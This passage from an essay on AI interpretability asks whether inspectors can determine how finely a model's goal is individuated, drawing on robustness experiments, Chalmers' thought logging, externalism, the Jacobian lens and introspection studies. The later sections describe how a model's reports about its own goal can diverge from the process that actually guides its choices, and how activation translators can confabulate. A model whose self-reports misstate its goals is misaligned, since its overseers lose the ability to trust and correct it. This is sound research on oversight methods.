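The inspector could also teach the model something new about one concept and see whether it carries over to the other. Chalmers discusses a method of editing a network so that it completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The edited network also advises people to fly to Rome to see the tower, but it doesn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "The Eiffel Tower". The network also seems to handle "Cheese" and "Fromage" quite separately. So if an inspector taught a model that triangular tiles are worth five points in some game, and it didn't apply this to trilateral tiles, she would have learned little, because the same thing might happen with a word and its French translation.

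### How models treat equivalent descriptions

Recent experiments show how much a change of description can affect a model, although they were not designed to distinguish equivalent concepts from synonyms. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 school mathematics problems before and after changes such as different names or numbers. When the model reasoned in words, its accuracy fell by only 1.3 percentage points, which gives a rough idea of how much variation to expect when the method of solution stays the same.

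Nath, Graf and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Robustness under Executable Reasoning Constraints in Large Language Models*, changed more than names and numbers. They took 85 algebra problems and gave each to five models as a story, as an equation and as an equation written out in words. One story is about George, who leaves town by bus at 20 miles per hour, walks back at 3, and takes six hours in all. The equation for the distance is

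$$x\left(\tfrac{1}{20} + \tfrac{1}{3}\right) = 6.$$

Accuracy varied with the form, though the average differences were modest, and having the models write computer code did not reliably reduce them. The forms have the same answer but require different work, because someone who starts from the story has to find the equation first. George also doesn't appear in the equation, so it differs in content from the story on almost any theory of content.

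Part of the effect of wording is predictable. *Same Task, Different Statement* (2026) tested models on rewritten versions of 1,064 problems in mathematics, logic and programming. In the original wording, models got between 43.7% and 63.6% right. The researchers then used what they had learned to choose rewrites for another 1,064 problems, and gained 11.0% on the ones they rewrote. In *MathAdv* (2026), experts wrote equivalent versions of theorems for models to prove. For most models, proving the original but failing on the new version was more common than the reverse. The numbers of theorems were small, but random errors would not favour one direction. The paper suggests that a new formulation may disrupt proof patterns a model has learned.

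The experiment closest to Frege's test is Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026), in *TREAT*. They asked whether models could recognise a theorem in an equivalent but unfamiliar form. For example, the statement $a \le b$ can become

$$\text{there is an } s \ge 0 \text{ such that } b = a + s,$$

or the claim that the smallest value of $(b - a - s)^2$, over all $s \ge 0$, is zero. In this way the familiar fact that one side of a triangle is never longer than the other two together becomes a statement about a number that makes up the difference.

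Mazdarani and Toxtli chose 160 theorems that all six of their models claimed to know and wrote six disguised versions of each. For each version, the models had to name the theorem or say that they recognised none.

| Model | Named the right theorem | Recognised none |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 60.73% | 17.81% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 52.81% | 38.02% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52.50% | 29.69% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 46.98% | 46.98% |
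| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 46.88% | 50.00% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 11.15% | 86.56% |

A model seems to recognise a theorem in one form but not in another, like the person who has counted seventeen angles and wonders about the sides. But the experiment didn't test whether the models could name the same theorems from their standard formulas, so we can't tell how many of the failures came from the disguise. A model that answers "none" may also be more cautious than the others rather than more ignorant. And the disguised formulas are often more complicated, which could cause errors even if the model represented both forms in the same way.

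*Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength* (2026) suggests another reason for care. In a task about personal relations, the models were 15.2% worse at identifying the person a description referred to than at writing a formula for the description, while people were 11.7% better at identifying the person. A model that handles the structure of a description better than its reference could treat "three-sided" and "three-angled" differently only because the descriptions differ. The gap was much smaller for a model that reasoned at length before answering, which again suggests that better reasoning can reduce such differences.

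### What a log of an AI system's thoughts would contain

Chalmers wants to interpret AI systems in terms of *propositional attitudes*, such as believing that something is so or wanting it to be so. He proposes a long-term project called *thought logging*, which would produce a running list of a system's most important attitudes. One of his sample entries is "Goal: I win this game of chess", followed by a judgement that a certain move will win. He also points to a format David Lewis offered in 1974, in which each entry records the degree to which a person believes or desires the proposition expressed by a given sentence.

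Suppose our agent's log contains "Goal: I have a triangular figure". If propositions are sets of possible worlds, the entry would be equally correct with "trilateral" in place of "triangular". If propositions are structures built from concepts, one entry could be right and the other wrong. Chalmers calls the structured view standard, but he also allows for states such as an animal's mental map, whose contents might be sets of possible worlds. He also leaves room for new categories that suit AI systems better than "belief" and "desire" do. His proposal therefore doesn't specify how finely a log must distinguish goals.

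It does suggest a practical way to avoid the choice. Chalmers would like to add *mechanism logging*, which records the internal mechanisms behind each attitude. The inspector could write "a triangle" in the list of goals and note beside it that the system finds triangles by counting angles. She would still have what she needed to predict how the system would behave and how its further training would go.

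Chalmers favours a theory in which the content of perception depends mainly on something like information, and the content of thought depends mainly on inferential role. If that is right, a network that only sorts pictures might have a single content for triangles, while a language model that reasons about geometry has two.

### Whether training history could settle the content

The theories so far base content on what a system responds to or how it reasons. *Externalism* holds that content also depends on a system's surroundings and history. In an example by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, a person on a distant planet is just like one on Earth, but the clear liquid in that planet's oceans isn't H₂O. When the two say "water", they refer to different liquids, though nothing in their heads explains the difference.

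Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, apply externalism to AI. In their example, a neural network called SmartCredit gives a loan applicant named Lucie a score of 550, and she asks what makes this number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The network's calculations don't help her, since they only turn numbers into other numbers. The same initial program, trained on different data, could have learned to assess political affiliation. But it was trained on millions of old cases scored by human credit assessors. Cappelen and Dever start from the thought that SmartCredit's outputs are about credit risk because of this history. They build on the philosopher Saul Kripke's view that a word gets its reference from a chain of past uses, and they adapt it because they think existing accounts fit humans too closely.

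Two teams might train identical networks on the same pictures, with one team labeling each picture by checking for three angles and the other by checking for three sides. If neither team makes a mistake, the labels are the same and so are the finished networks. No test on the networks could tell them apart, but an externalist could say that one represents figures as triangular and the other as trilateral, because their trainers checked for different properties.

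This would require more than ordinary externalism about reference. Every triangular figure in the first network's history was also trilateral, so a causal connection with one is a connection with the other. On the modal theory, there is also only one property for the networks to refer to. So the history would have to pass on the trainers' *way of thinking* about that property. That is possible, but the water and credit-score examples don't support it, since they concern which thing a state is about. The trainers may not have a settled way of thinking either, if Pruss is right about the word "triangle".

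*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that speakers' intentions fix what words in general refer to. When someone says that a bat is stuck in the window, for example, her intention determines whether she means an animal or a piece of sporting equipment. An inspector who accepted this would have to find out what a model intended by "triangular" before using its answers as evidence, which again raises the question of how to read the model's internal states.

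Language models have a closer connection to human ways of thinking than SmartCredit does, because they learn from text in which people use both "triangular" and "trilateral". Chalmers mentions the view that a model's words inherit their meanings from the language it learned. If so, "trilateral" has its usual sense when a model writes it. But we can't infer from this which goal concept formed later, when the model was rewarded for choosing certain figures, because that concept might not be connected to either word.

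Even if their histories gave the two teams' networks different contents, the networks would behave the same way and respond identically to further training. Chalmers suggests that interpreters can often use *narrow content* instead, which depends only on a system's internal states. The two networks have the same internal states and so the same narrow content. Narrow content is more useful to an inspector who wants to know what a system will do.

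### Translating activations into words

The inspector could try to translate a model's activations into English instead of questioning the model. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues introduce a method called the *Jacobian lens*. Anthropic's July 2026 summary, *A global workspace in language models*, compares what the lens reveals to the part of our brain activity that we can describe, control and reason with.

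For each layer $\ell$ of a model, the method estimates how a small change in the activations $h_\ell$ would change the activations of the final layer, $h_{\text{final}}$, at the same point in the text or later. It averages this over 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \operatorname{mean}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right].$$

Multiplying $h_\ell$ by $J_\ell$ gives an estimate of the final activations, and the model's last step converts this estimate into a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens are the words that the activations, on average, dispose the model to say.

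These words can correspond to something the model is using. When Gurnee and colleagues asked the model how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" appeared in the lens, though it was in neither the question nor the answer. When they swapped the activation pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, such swaps led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to give the answer for the new concept in 70% of trials.

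But the lens would be poor at distinguishing "three-sided" from "three-angled". It produces single tokens, so it would list "three" and "sides" separately, without showing that they belong together. However a model represents triangles, "three", "sides" and "angles" might all appear in the same list. The lens also measures which words the model is disposed to output. If people write about three-sided figures more often than three-angled ones, "sides" may score higher for that reason, rather than because the model picks out triangles by their sides.

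An English word in the lens can mark a representation that the model uses for words in another language. When the model had to give the opposite of the Chinese word for "small", the English word "big" appeared in the lens. Swapping the pattern for "big" with the one for "long" changed the model's answer to the Chinese word for "long". In the same way, "sides" could mark a representation that the model also uses when it talks about angles.

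The lens leaves out most of what a model represents. Gurnee and colleagues recorded the activations that distinguished one concept from others and split them into a part they could build from the lens's patterns and a remainder. The first part typically accounted for only 6–7% of the variation but had far more influence on what the model reported. The researchers asked the model to think of something and then tried to replace its choice. Swapping the first part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. A difference between angles and sides could be in the remainder, where it might affect the model's choices without affecting its words.

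Other methods translate activations into whole phrases. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys several of these, including using the model itself to explain its activations and training a model to put activations into words. Such a translator could write "a closed figure with three sides", which the lens can't. However, Gurnee and colleagues warn that these methods may *confabulate*, producing descriptions with no basis in the activations. A translator that has often seen the phrase "three-sided figure" might add "three-sided" to any description of a triangle.

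### What models report about themselves

A model's own reports have similar weaknesses. Gurnee and colleagues told a model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and asked it to report what it noticed. When they added the pattern for a word such as "lightning" to the activations on the question, the model named that word in most trials, so its reports can reflect its internal state. But when they added nothing and wrote the start of an answer in which the model claimed to have noticed a thought, its most likely next word was "elephant". They found "elephant" in the lens while the model was reading the question, so this answer also had an internal cause, but nobody had implanted the thought.

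Reports can also be about a representation that the model isn't using for the task. In another experiment, researchers swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model read a passage in Spanish. The model answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The results were similar across eight passages.

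An inspector who asks a model about its goal may not learn what process guides its choices, which is what she needs to know. The model might answer that it wants three-sided figures, and reason from that answer when she asks further questions, while a different process chooses the figures. This mismatch is especially likely for a goal that the model has practised often, because Gurnee and colleagues found that routine tasks tend not to depend on the patterns in the lens.

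### Separating the goal from the translator's habits

To find out where a translator's words come from, the inspector needs networks whose methods she already knows. She could train one language model to choose figures by their angles and another to choose them by their sides, then test both on open chains to confirm the difference. She would then train two translators on activations from both models. The first translator's training texts would usually call triangles "three-sided", and the second's would usually call them "three-angled". Both sets of texts would describe open chains correctly, so that each translator learns the difference between sides and angles.

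| Model | Where the words come from | First translator | Second translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses by angles | translator's habits | "three-sided" | "three-angled" |
| Chooses by sides | translator's habits | "three-sided" | "three-angled" |
| Chooses by angles | the model | "three-angled" | "three-angled" |
| Chooses by sides | the model | "three-sided" | "three-sided" |

If the description depends on the translator rather than the model, she should ignore the choice of words. If it depends on the model, she has some reason to trust the translators on a model whose method she doesn't know, though that model may differ from the ones she trained.

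A translator could pass this test by finding a record of angles that has no effect on the model's choices, so the inspector has to intervene on the activations behind the phrase. She can suppress the model's check that a figure is closed and see which open chains it accepts, as with networks A and B. If she can predict these choices from the translator's phrase, she has evidence that the phrase describes how the model picks out its goal. Replacing "three sides" with "three angles" while the model chooses among closed figures won't provide this evidence.
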